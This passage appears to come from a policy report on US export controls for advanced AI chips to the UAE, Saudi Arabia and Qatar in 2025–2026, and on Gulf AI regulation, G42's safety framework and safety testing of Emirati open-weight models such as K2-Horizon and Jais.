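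| Requirement | Who it applied to | What it protected |
|---|---|---|
| Certify that data centers would follow the bureau's security guidelines | Universal status | Chips and model weights from theft or diversion |
| Disclose business with governments and militaries in arms-embargoed countries | Both kinds of status | American technology from use by rivals |
| Get separate approval for the operator if it didn't own the chips | Both kinds | Chips from misuse by an unapproved company |
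| Give 180 days' notice before bringing chips to a new data center | Universal status | The government's ability to track chips |
| Keep at least 75% of computing power in the United States and favored countries, and no more than 7% in any other country | Universal status | The largest clusters from diversion |
| Keep at least half of computing power in the United States | American companies with universal status | The American lead in AI |
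| Stay under a limit on computing power in each country | National status | The American lead, and large clusters from diversion |

All of these are security conditions, because they protect American technology or the American lead. Protecting weights also reduces one kind of harm, since a thief could strip out a model's safeguards. But it doesn't stop the company that trained the model from leaving safeguards out.

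### The arguments over the rule

The bureau's main argument was that if only some countries needed licenses, buyers could get around the rule by purchasing chips in a country that didn't. It cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips they couldn't get at home. The bureau also argued that stolen model weights are even harder to contain than stolen chips, because anyone who has them can copy them and send them abroad instantly.

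A published rule also had an advantage over private deals like G42's. Emirati officials had complained to CSIS that American requirements kept changing and that nobody had told them how their country could earn a better classification. The Diffusion Rule told companies how much computing power they could have in each quarter until 2027. This might have helped them trust that the United States would reward compliance, though the bureau planned to review later limits every year.

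Many countries in the middle group disliked the rule. The European Commission objected that the United States was restricting sales to some EU members, and said that letting all of them buy chips without limits was in America's interest. For countries that wanted a lot of compute, the rule also favored American cloud companies over local ones. The three data centers that G42 was building for Microsoft would hold nearly 100,000 H100s, twice the UAE's cap. Universal status would have let Microsoft put up to 7 percent of its computing power in the UAE, which was enough to fill the data centers if it had at least 1.4 million H100s' worth worldwide. A local company would have needed national status, which had tighter limits. The easiest way to get around the cap was therefore to let in an American operator that had to obey the US government.

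Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, said the rule would weaken the United States without making it more secure. Critics also warned that customers would turn to China. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) argues that earlier American restrictions gave Huawei an opening in the Gulf, but says there was no documented wave of customers switching. China also couldn't supply advanced chips on the same scale at the time. The risk of losing customers was probably greater in the long run than in the rule's first year.

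On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department said the rule would have held back American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class partners. It also promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The replacement was still pending in October, and by then the Trump administration had begun licensing chips for the Gulf through individual deals.

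The rule formally took effect in January, but exporters didn't have to comply until May 15, and the US government dropped the rule before then. Nobody can know how many companies would have sought approved status, or whether governments would have offered assurances to raise their caps. The rule's failure to last is better evidence about American politics than about whether conditions on compute work.

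The Biden administration was concerned about AI safety at home, and a 2023 executive order directed the government to collect the results of developers' red-team tests on powerful models. The AI Diffusion Rule, which set terms for most of the world, included no similar requirement in its conditions for approved data centers abroad.

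## The Gulf chip agreements of 2025 and 2026

After dropping the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration negotiated with the Gulf states one at a time. Between May 2025 and November 2026 it approved advanced chips for the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and let a short list of buyers in the UAE import them without a license. In return it asked mainly for security measures and investment. None of the published terms requires anyone to test an AI model.

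### From a planned campus to the first chips

On May 15, 2025, President Trump helped unveil plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the United States agreed to support the first part, a 1-gigawatt data center. G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies. According to the department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), only American hyperscalers (the biggest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers would get the campus's computing power, and the two governments would cooperate on customer checks.

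The UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own. It also agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, according to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters story published by KSL. The UAE thus committed to changing domestic rules in return for chips, but the aim was to stop American technology from leaking.

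Sources told Reuters that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Democratic minority on the Senate Banking Committee, puts G42's share at 20 percent, or 100,000 chips a year.

Chip deliveries were slow because sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed licenses under older rules. When American and Emirati officials first met to carry out the framework, the American side called its commitments "ironclad" but made chip access conditional on "demonstrable security compliance", according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*.

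The first big approval came in November 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says the department reportedly agreed only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges.

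These orders were small compared with what the companies wanted. G42 got about a third of its reported yearly share, and Humain had talked of 600,000 chips over three years. A gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips, according to an estimate in a memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of the planned campus's capacity.

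Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. G42 (2025) said it would run the chips under its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system approved under US export control guidelines. In February 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that G42 had also agreed to build a monitoring system. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that American officials could use the system to check whether anyone was using G42's clusters in ways that broke US export rules. The system would give the United States the panopticon effect in data centers that an Emirati company owns. By July, however, G42 had received only a first batch of chips.

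### What the July 2026 rule changed

The United States sorts countries into groups that help determine which controlled goods they can buy without a license. On July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE out of two groups that face extra limits on chemical, biological and missile technology and into group A:5, which includes India, South Korea and many European allies. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the change mainly to the US-UAE military partnership and the UAE's support for American interests, including in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran.

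Other countries in group A:5 can generally buy AI chips without a license. The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) still requires one for the UAE unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list.

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips | Other sensitive goods, such as some military items | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license | Often no individual license | None |
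| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No license | Not covered | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license | Often no individual license | None |
| Everyone else | License needed | Not covered | – |

State-owned companies don't count as government agencies, so companies such as the telecom company e& and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX still need a license for AI chips. The bureau says it intends to look favorably on applications involving MGX. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Commerce secretary has 30 days to decide.

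The rule ended the review of each sale to buyers on the list. That also took away the bureau's usual way of imposing conditions on those sales, since the bureau had attached the November 2025 security and reporting requirements to its approvals. The rule doesn't replace those requirements with any physical security standard, customer check or reporting duty for AI chips. It also doesn't mention existing licenses, so it doesn't expressly lift the original terms on chips that G42 already had.

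The rule also ended other restrictions that had little to do with AI. Before July, for example, an American company could not use the usual exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile-technology export controls at an Emirati trade fair. The rule also removed limits on Americans' support for certain Emirati drone and missile programs.

Just Security says the rule gave the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology. That is a fair description of the quantity allowed, because the rule sets no cap. But G42's permission lasts only 270 days, and approved buyers must still follow general controls on dangerous end uses and users.

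Just Security also warned that Chinese companies could now rent the chips remotely, because the limits on remote rental had been in the licenses. This gap was serious in July, but the United States narrowed it in November with its rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new control is in the part of the export regulations that the July approvals don't override, so it covers G42 too.

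The November rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced control on model weights. Officials could have used that control to limit which models American companies store in the Gulf.

### The price of a permanent license

G42 and Core42 will lose their approved status on April 6, 2027, unless they "become U.S. companies" or the bureau approves them again. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the rule never defines what it means to become a U.S. company. Just Security says Emirati officials have reportedly promised a G42 "mostly owned by U.S. investors".

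Bloomberg later reported, according to TNW, that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies and were also considering setting up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment.

If Americans owned and ran G42, the US government could give its headquarters orders about chips already in Abu Dhabi. If G42's present owners instead controlled a new American company, the government would have legal authority over that company but much less influence over the people in charge. The bureau can choose which arrangement counts, and the uncertainty gives it leverage until April.

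The July rule therefore loosened control over individual shipments but called for a much larger concession than any G42 had made before. In 2024 the company gave up Huawei equipment, and in early 2026 it agreed to let American officials monitor its clusters. Now its owners may have to give up control of the company. TNW notes that G42 received only temporary permission in return for each earlier concession.

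### Qatar and the terms compared

Morgan Lewis expected the UAE's arrangement to become the template for other Gulf states, but the November 2026 agreement with Qatar looks different. It allows up to 100,000 chips for QAI, the country's national AI company, and 200,000 for data centers run by American companies, all through 2028. The U.S. Department of Commerce will authorize these exports up to a fixed limit, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will keep checking compliance. The announcement includes no requirement that QAI become an American company.

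The table compares the published terms of each deal. "Unpublished" means that officials mentioned requirements of this kind without giving details.

| | UAE framework, May 2025 | G42 and Humain, November 2025 | UAE rule, July 2026 | Qatar, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1 GW of a planned 5 GW | Up to 35,000 GB300s each | No cap for approved buyers | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 |
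| Physical security | "Robust US security standards" | Unpublished | None stated for chips | Required, details unpublished |
| Remote access | American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers only | None stated | None stated; separate worldwide limit since November 2026 | Required, details unpublished |
| Customer checks | Joint work to strengthen them | None stated | None stated | Required, details unpublished |
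| Reporting and monitoring | Joint working group | Required, with US monitoring | None stated for chips | US monitoring |
| Investment | UAE matches its own data centers in the US | None stated | UAE reaffirmed the matching pledge | Cites a 2025 economic deal worth at least $1.2 trillion |
| Dealings with China | No diversion of US technology | None stated | General export controls still apply | None stated |
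| AI safety standard | None | None stated | None | None stated |

The nearest thing to a safety standard is a phrase in the UAE framework about efforts to "responsibly deploy AI infrastructure". The framework doesn't define responsible deployment or assign anyone to check it. The unpublished requirements could contain something stronger, but officials describe them as security and reporting requirements. The Middle East Institute's memo recommends that the Commerce Department publish them so that companies know what to expect. The memo's own list of what they should cover includes site security and technology leaks but not model testing.

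The July rule lacks the ban on surveillance that was in Microsoft's private 2024 deal with G42, and it lets Emirati government agencies get chips without a license. CSIS describes systems in Abu Dhabi and Dubai that use AI to recognize faces and interpret behavior on thousands of cameras, and warns that they could further restrict political speech. The same agencies also got easier access to some goods that the United States restricts for crime-control reasons. Washington didn't use this deal to limit how the Emirati state watches people, though other export rules may still block particular sales.

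### What the Gulf states have to bargain with

American companies want things from the Gulf too, which makes a US threat to cut off its chips less believable.

Energy is the most obvious example. OpenAI has announced plans for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and another 10 gigawatts of chips designed with Broadcom. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a survey in which Americans' opposition to data centers near them rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months of 2026. It also cites an International Energy Agency estimate that grid problems could delay about 20 percent of planned data center projects. The Gulf has cheap power and governments that can approve big projects quickly. According to a model that Just Security describes, connecting a 100-megawatt data center before the war with Iran took about 22 months in the UAE and 24 months in the United States.

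This is only a two-month advantage, so price and the scale of available power probably matter more than speed. The Abu Dhabi campus would also be within 3,200 kilometers of nearly half the world's population, which would make it useful for serving customers in Asia and Africa.

Gulf governments can also attract data centers by offering foreign companies friendlier rules. CSIS describes Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies", where foreign governments and firms would keep their data and systems under their own national laws. A host that offers this gives up some of its power to regulate AI on its territory, even if no supplier has demanded it.

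The region's other big attraction is money. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and a senior Emirati official said in June that his country was exceeding its commitments (UAE Embassy, 2026). That is the UAE's own judgment, and a pledge this large is hard to audit because it can include investments that would have happened anyway.

Gulf investors also own parts of American technology companies. In March 2025 the US government approved G42's investment in Cerebras, which competes with Nvidia, and in January 2026 MGX took a 15 percent stake in TikTok's new US business. MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI as well, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. An AI developer that relies on Gulf money, and hopes for more, has a reason to lobby Washington against cutting its investors off, even though these minority stakes don't let the Gulf states run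 the companies.

The war gave the UAE a different kind of leverage. According to TNW, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42's chair, Sheikh Tahnoon, approached the White House directly after the fighting began. The July rule describes the UAE's part in the campaign as a "key role". Chips were part of what Washington gave in return for military help, and its need for a wartime ally left it in a poor position to demand AI safety laws from the UAE.

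### The Trump family's deals

Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay about $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons had launched. Senate Banking Democrats cite reports that Trump family companies received at least $187 million up front. The family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy and a co-founder of World Liberty, reportedly received at least $31 million. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, later joined World Liberty's board. In May 2025, MGX used World Liberty's new digital currency for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange.

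The Democrats list ten later decisions that helped the UAE, including the chip approvals, and say these decisions raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Helberg rejected this at the February hearing. He said critics were assuming the UAE had obtained technology it couldn't otherwise have had, but that the United States wants to export AI chips. TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

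The conflict of interest is serious, but the order of events doesn't prove that the money secured the chips. G42 waited ten months after the World Liberty deal for its approval, and Humain, which had no part in that deal, got the same number of chips on the same day. The July rule favored the UAE alone, which fits the Democrats' suspicion better. But the UAE had just helped in a war and was one of two countries, along with India, that the United States had named a Major Defense Partner. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. This uncertainty is a problem for other client states, which can't tell whether good compliance will earn them chips or whether they need friends in the president's circle.

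### Missiles hit the data centers

Data centers in the Gulf became targets in the war with Iran, although some observers had thought before the war that Gulf states were buying American AI systems partly to give the United States a reason to defend them. Data centers in Bahrain and the UAE were among Iran's first targets after American and Israeli strikes on the country, and in July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles again hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain. Just Security wrote that month that Amazon's cloud servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also threatened Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI on the Abu Dhabi campus.

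A client state that moved its data centers home to protect itself from a foreign supplier could still lose them to an attack within minutes. The published terms of the chip agreements include no promise to defend the buildings.

The war also made Gulf compute more expensive. According to Just Security, a data center in the UAE is likely to earn lower returns than one in the United States if construction takes six months longer, building costs other than computing equipment rise 10 percent, and war insurance costs 0.5 percent of the total investment each year. CSIS earlier priced the AI chips for one gigawatt at $20 billion to $24 billion, so insuring the chips alone at that rate would cost $100 million to $120 million a year.

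The assumptions are fairly mild for a region under missile attack, and they don't include the cost of a direct hit. But a comparison of average returns may matter less to a company that can't get enough power in the United States at any price.

The attacks therefore made the Gulf less attractive commercially just as the UAE's military help strengthened its political case. This may explain why the July rule was so generous. Just Security calls the rule a "lifeline" and argues that officials wanted both to revive stalled AI projects and to reward a supporter. The rule also gave American companies the fewest restrictions of any commercial buyers, but removing the license requirement won't by itself persuade a company that fears missile attacks to build in the Gulf.

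Satellite images suggested that construction at Stargate UAE continued during the war. In October 2026, Humain announced 84 more megawatts of Nvidia computing, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). But Gulf investors are also diversifying. MGX has increased its investment in a data center near Paris that will serve the French developer Mistral, and the Saudi oil company Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing firm.

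### Hold the chips back or spread them?

Americans who want tighter controls see compute as something to ration and trade. Just Security argues that control over compute may become one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets, and that the administration gave it away in July while asking for very little. Supporters of tighter controls also worry that Chinese companies will use Gulf data centers to get around export controls, and that sending chips to Abu Dhabi leaves fewer for American developers.

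The administration and its supporters want American technology to spread before China's does. The Middle East Institute's memo argues that the United States can't stay ahead of China on domestic capacity alone and needs partners with energy and money. It also predicts that countries in Africa and South Asia will connect to American systems through the Gulf. CSIS notes that the UAE has committed $1 billion to AI infrastructure and services in Africa, where Chinese technology has often been stronger.

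So far, the evidence on concessions mostly favors rationing. G42 gave up Huawei and accepted monitoring while it was waiting for chips, and it began discussing American ownership as a deadline approached. The UAE also came under pressure to deliver its investments before the November 2025 approval. G42 probably wouldn't have offered all this if it could already buy what it wanted. Just Security's complaint about July is also too strong, because the requirement to become an American company could turn out to be a very large concession.

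The evidence so far gives less support to the argument that delay would drive the Gulf to China. G42 waited more than a year for most of its chips, and Emirati leaders were openly frustrated, but there is no public sign that G42 went back to Huawei. American chips were better, and China had few advanced chips to spare. CSIS still considers China a viable alternative for both Saudi Arabia and the UAE, so a longer delay, or one that started when Chinese chips were closer in quality, might still drive them to China.

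Leakage to China is harder to judge. Senate Banking Democrats cite a Financial Times report that American intelligence officials believed G42 had supplied technology that helped China improve its missiles. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had since cut its ties to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the November rule should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing limits. The administration thus accepted the critics' general point about remote access four months after it had made the Gulf's license requirements easier to avoid. But the rule doesn't show that Gulf data centers were a main source of the problem, and none of the five countries it singled out for new license requirements is in the Gulf.

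Under the UAE's matching pledge, if Abu Dhabi builds one gigawatt at home, it pays for another in the United States, so America keeps at least half of the new capacity. The pledge is meant to address the worry about scarce chips, but it doesn't increase their supply. At the Middle East Institute's rate of chips per gigawatt, the two sites would need about a million chips, so when supply is tight the pledge could worsen the shortage for everyone else.

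Saudi Arabia's phone networks complicate both sides' arguments. The kingdom got as many chips as the UAE in November 2025 while Huawei was still supplying the 5G network of STC, its largest operator. Buying American AI systems has not yet pushed out Chinese technology there. Supporters of rationing could say that Washington should have demanded Huawei's removal before approving any chips. That might have worked, but earlier pressure had failed, even with fighter jets at stake. In the UAE, the prospect of chips has so far changed G42 more than the rest of the country.

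Supporters of exports also claim that countries will adopt American AI standards along with American technology. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 takes this view. CSIS is doubtful, because a country that hosts the technology also decides how people use it. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform, for example, handles health care, licenses and other public services with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, but the emirate's government sets the rules for it.

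## AI safety rules and national models in the Gulf states

The published terms of the chip agreements don't require the Gulf states to test or regulate AI, but these states have made choices about both. The United Arab Emirates has more than thirty provisions on advanced AI, almost none of them binding. G42 has published a safety framework, and a university in Abu Dhabi tests its models on questions about the royal family. American pressure may have influenced G42's framework, but it doesn't explain the other choices well.

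### The UAE has many rules but few binding ones

The best guide to Emirati AI rules is again the twenty-jurisdiction survey by Schwab and colleagues, although it doesn't cover Saudi Arabia or Qatar. In June and July 2026, five researchers reviewed each jurisdiction's laws, official guidance, strategies and bills and found 382 provisions on general-purpose AI in 101 documents. They also recorded when a full search found nothing on a subject. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction. The survey leaves out defense and national security. Nobody on the team read Arabic well, so they relied on AI translation and outside experts for Arabic texts.

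Only two of the UAE's 32 provisions were binding. Both are data protection rules in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own commercial laws, and they allow certain commercial uses of AI only under set conditions.

In a 2026 guidance note, the UAE's central bank said it expects banks to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. Although the note is only guidance, a bank that ignores it risks its license. The reviews help protect banks from attack, but they don't test whether a model is dangerous.

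The UAE's ethics documents go further on paper. They rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people, and they contain nearly three-quarters of the survey's prohibitions on loss of control, meaning AI that people can't correct or shut down. But most of the UAE's prohibitions use the word "should", so companies don't have to obey them. The UAE also has no provision on reporting serious AI incidents.

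The UAE does have agencies that could enforce stricter rules. Of the 31 bodies in the survey that governments created or proposed specifically for AI, only four have enforcement powers. Two are Emirati, including a federal AI authority set up in June 2026. The others are the EU's AI Office and a Kenyan office that exists only in a bill.

The table compares the UAE with four countries whose companies could generally buy American AI chips without a license when the survey closed.

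| | Provisions | Binding and in force | On incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44 | 12 | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 32 | 2 | 0 |
| Japan | 25 | 0 | 2 |
| India | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 | 1 |

The AI laws of these four countries are no more similar to each other than to the UAE's, which suggests that dependence on American licenses does not have a strong effect on AI law. Half of South Korea's provisions are binding and none of Japan's are. Brazil, which didn't need chip licenses until November 2026, had 18 binding provisions, second only to the EU's 26.

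These laws also differ in content. Britain's binding provisions are all in laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on developers of general-purpose models. South Korea's provisions do apply to developers. In their detailed findings, Schwab and colleagues count Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 AI law as a binding duty to evaluate models, although in their summary they list only the EU as having one.

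This comparison can't rule out American influence on the UAE, because the sample has only one Gulf state and the researchers didn't choose countries at random. They also took their categories largely from EU, OECD and G7 documents, which helps the EU look thorough. They coded what documents require rather than what happens in practice. A Japanese expert told them that Japanese companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan's score of zero makes its rules look weaker than they are.

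### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the international bodies

All six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council have published national AI strategies (Soliman, 2026, *AI, the Gulf, and the US*). These set goals for investment, skills and industry but don't bind developers. In 2025 neither Saudi Arabia nor Qatar had a general AI law. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority had published voluntary ethics principles and guidelines on generative AI. Qatar's central bank had issued AI rules for the financial firms it supervises, so Qatar's firmest rules came from a regulator that already had power over its industry.

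The Gulf states have also stayed mostly outside the institutions that test advanced models. Eleven jurisdictions in the survey have an AI safety institute or a similar body, but the UAE does not. No Gulf state was a founding member of the international network of such institutes in November 2024, and none was among the non-European states that negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention.

The Gulf states have been more willing to sign summit declarations. Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but not Qatar, signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments agreed that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. In February 2025 the UAE signed the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States refused to sign. The UAE did so while waiting for American chips, so it evidently didn't feel obliged to follow Washington on every AI question. It also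 had a reason to please France, the host, because it had just agreed to finance a large AI campus there.

UN votes are less informative. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States proposed, by consensus in March 2024, so supporting it doesn't set the Gulf states apart.

### What two Abu Dhabi developers promised in Seoul

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Two were from Abu Dhabi: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research body that develops the Falcon models. The signatories promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, to test their models against it, and not to develop or release a model whose risks they couldn't keep below it. They also promised to publish their plans by the Paris summit in February 2025.

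G42 published its plan on time, but TII had apparently not published one by the end of the year. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a report by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies as of December, and TII isn't among them. TII kept releasing models, including Falcon Arabic and Falcon-H1 in 2025. It could argue that these weren't advanced enough for the commitments to apply, but a published framework would have let outsiders judge that argument.

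G42's framework begins with two capability thresholds, one for biological threats and one for cyberattacks. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon, or help design new weapons much more damaging than existing ones. A February 2025 announcement on PR Newswire also mentioned thresholds for autonomous decision-making, but G42 lists autonomy only as a possible later addition.

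G42's framework calls for the company to test models throughout their development and use, and to apply stronger safeguards as the risk rises. It has separate levels for misuse and for theft.

| Level | Against misuse | Against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | No significant security risk, so G42 may release the model openly |
| 2 | Monitoring in real time, filtering of prompts, detection of unusual behavior | Access controls and simulated attacks |
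| 3 | Red-teaming and gradual release | Encryption, and access that needs more than one party |
| 4 | "Maximum safety protocols" | "Maximum security measures" |

The theft column overlaps with what the United States wants from anyone who holds its technology, so G42 had a reason to adopt it even if it didn't care about the safety standard in the misuse column.

Most of the people who check compliance work for G42. One committee approves frontier models and sensitive uses, and another can recommend changes to a project or halt it. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the second committee as independent of G42's teams, but the council at the top of the system gets its authority from the chief executive. G42 promised annual external reviews when it announced the framework, but eight months later the transparency report still described external audits as something G42 "will"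 do.

Weak outside checks are normal in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks and gave G42 25 percent for having an executive in charge of risk, a low score but above the median of zero. METR found all nine of the elements it looked for in G42's framework, including conditions for halting development. However, it checked only whether each element was present, not how strong it was, and METR and another nonprofit, SaferAI, had helped G42 write the framework.

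### Were later models tested as promised?

The transparency report doesn't settle this, because it mostly describes committees, checklists and training courses rather than test results for particular models. Intelligent CIO Middle East reports that G42 built an "X-Risks Leaderboard" for cyber, chemical and biological risks, so the company was at least developing relevant tests.

The most detailed published results come from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which worked with G42 on the reasoning model K2 Think. *K2-Think* (2025) reports an overall safety score of 0.75, averaged over four groups of tests. The model did well against obvious attacks and worse against indirect ones, and its developers said it needed improvement. Its successor did better, and *K2-V2* (2025) reports safety rates above 95 percent in most categories across 72 sets of tests, including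 more than 97 percent for chemistry and biology.

These tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, while G42's thresholds concern how much the model could help someone who got past its refusals. A model can therefore do well on the tests and still be dangerous by G42's thresholds. The difference matters a lot for open-weight models like these because users can retrain them. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on the newest version of the UAE's main Arabic model, cites research showing that even harmless retraining can weaken a model's safeguards.

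In November 2026 MBZUAI released K2-Horizon, a family of six open-weight models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) includes safety tests of the models in conversation and as agents, but it treats whether they could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as "out of scope". MBZUAI never signed the Seoul commitments, so it didn't break a promise. G42's promise applies more directly to Jais 3, which G42's company Inception42 helped to build on K2-Horizon. Under G42's framework, only models with no significant security risk are candidates for open release. Determining that requires testing a model's dangerous abilities, and there was no published test of this kind for K2-Horizon that Jais 3's developers could use.

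The risk may still be small. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. K2-Horizon's largest model uses 23.6 billion parameters at a time and trained on about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × (23.6 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about four times the compute used for the largest model. The 32-billion-parameter version took nearly twice as much compute as the largest model because it uses all its parameters for every token, but that is still less than half the EU threshold. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and a model must also meet two other conditions.

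Compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. K2-Horizon's largest model comes close to one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a test of software tool use. Its main weakness is expert-level science, so it is less likely to be much help in making a biological weapon.

### Political limits in the national models

Gulf developers have good nonpolitical reasons to train their own models. More than 400 million people use Arabic every day, and most models handle its dialects worse than its formal written form. But a model that answers questions about the Gulf in Arabic also has to respond to questions about rulers, religion and dissent.

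The clearest evidence of political sensitivity is in K2-Horizon's safety tests, which include four benchmarks specific to the UAE, covering its government bodies, royal family and leadership. The developers treated these subjects as part of safety but left out weapons of mass destruction. They must have included these tests deliberately, but the tests don't prove that they trained the model to praise anyone. A benchmark on the royal family could penalize insults, factual mistakes or fair criticism.

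Jais takes a more balanced approach. *Jais 2* (2026) uses an Arabic benchmark that scores answers from both a governmental and an oppositional perspective, and Jais 3 keeps this distinction. A ministry might see danger in an answer about a protest that the protesters consider harmless, so scoring from both perspectives makes a one-sided model easier to spot. But Jais 2's criteria also include national security and stability, which governments in the region often cite to restrict speech.

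The Jais 2 team also wrote a safety prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question. The prompt made both the small and large versions more cautious. Anyone running the open weights can leave it out, so it affects only services whose operators choose to use it.

Less evidence is available about the other national models. Jais 3 describes Saudi Arabia's ALLaM as using "preference alignment", which means training a model on judgments about which of two answers is better. Those judgments could easily reflect political values, but nearly every chatbot is trained in a similar way, so the term doesn't reveal which answers the judges preferred. Jais 3 covers only the architecture of a recent Arabic version of Falcon and how Qatar's Fanar handles images and software tools. None of this shows how the models will answer questions about a king or an emir.

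K2-Horizon is the easiest to investigate because MBZUAI released 21.6 terabytes of training data and 380 checkpoints (copies of the models saved during training). Researchers can compare checkpoints to see when a model started avoiding a subject. For the last stages of training, where developers usually shape a model's values, MBZUAI published tools for recreating the data instead of the data itself. That is still much more than the leading American developers disclose.

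### American models in the Gulf

American companies could also adapt their own models to suit Gulf governments. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide, as part of the Stargate UAE project. That November, Elon Musk's xAI and Saudi Arabia's Humain announced plans to deploy Grok models across the kingdom. These plans concern access to the models and don't show that either developer changed its model's responses.

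Reported work on a UAE version of ChatGPT raises that question more directly. A version that understood Emirati Arabic and local regulations would be ordinary localization, but if an American company made it refuse to discuss political prisoners to satisfy a client state, that would be an alignment choice. The buyer would then be influencing the supplier. The reports alone don't establish that OpenAI has agreed to such limits.

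### Pressure, reputation or politics at home

American chip pressure can't explain the UAE's early AI policy. The country created an AI ministry in 2017 and published ethics principles in 2022, while the United States didn't extend its chip license requirement to the UAE until October 2023. The UAE's government wanted to attract technology companies, so it had its own reasons to look both ambitious and responsible. Its new federal AI authority appeared a month before the United States relaxed its export rules in July 2026, but US officials attributed the change in rules to military cooperation.

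The strongest evidence of American influence is the safety framework G42 published. G42 signed the Seoul commitments a month after making a deal with Microsoft that included promises on responsible AI. TII, which is in the same city, signed the same commitments without such a deal and apparently didn't publish a framework. This comparison covers only two organizations, and they differ in other ways. G42 sells AI services abroad and wanted to build data centers for American companies, so it had more to gain from a good reputation.

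Other evidence points to reputation. The Seoul signatories included the South Korean companies Naver and Samsung, which didn't need to win over US licensing officials, and China's Zhipu. G42 says it classifies its AI systems in line with the EU's AI Act, and by October 2025, 92 percent of its full-time employees had taken a course that covers the act. The EU doesn't supply G42's chips, but it is a large market with binding rules. G42's promises to Microsoft and its wish to win foreign customers probably both mattered. Nothing public shows that the US government demanded the framework.

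Domestic politics best explains why developers of the national models pay attention to what the models say about rulers. Emirati law already makes it a crime to ridicule the state online, so a university that receives government support would want to know how its chatbot talks about the royal family, regardless of who supplied the chips.

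## The June 2026 order that cut off two Anthropic models

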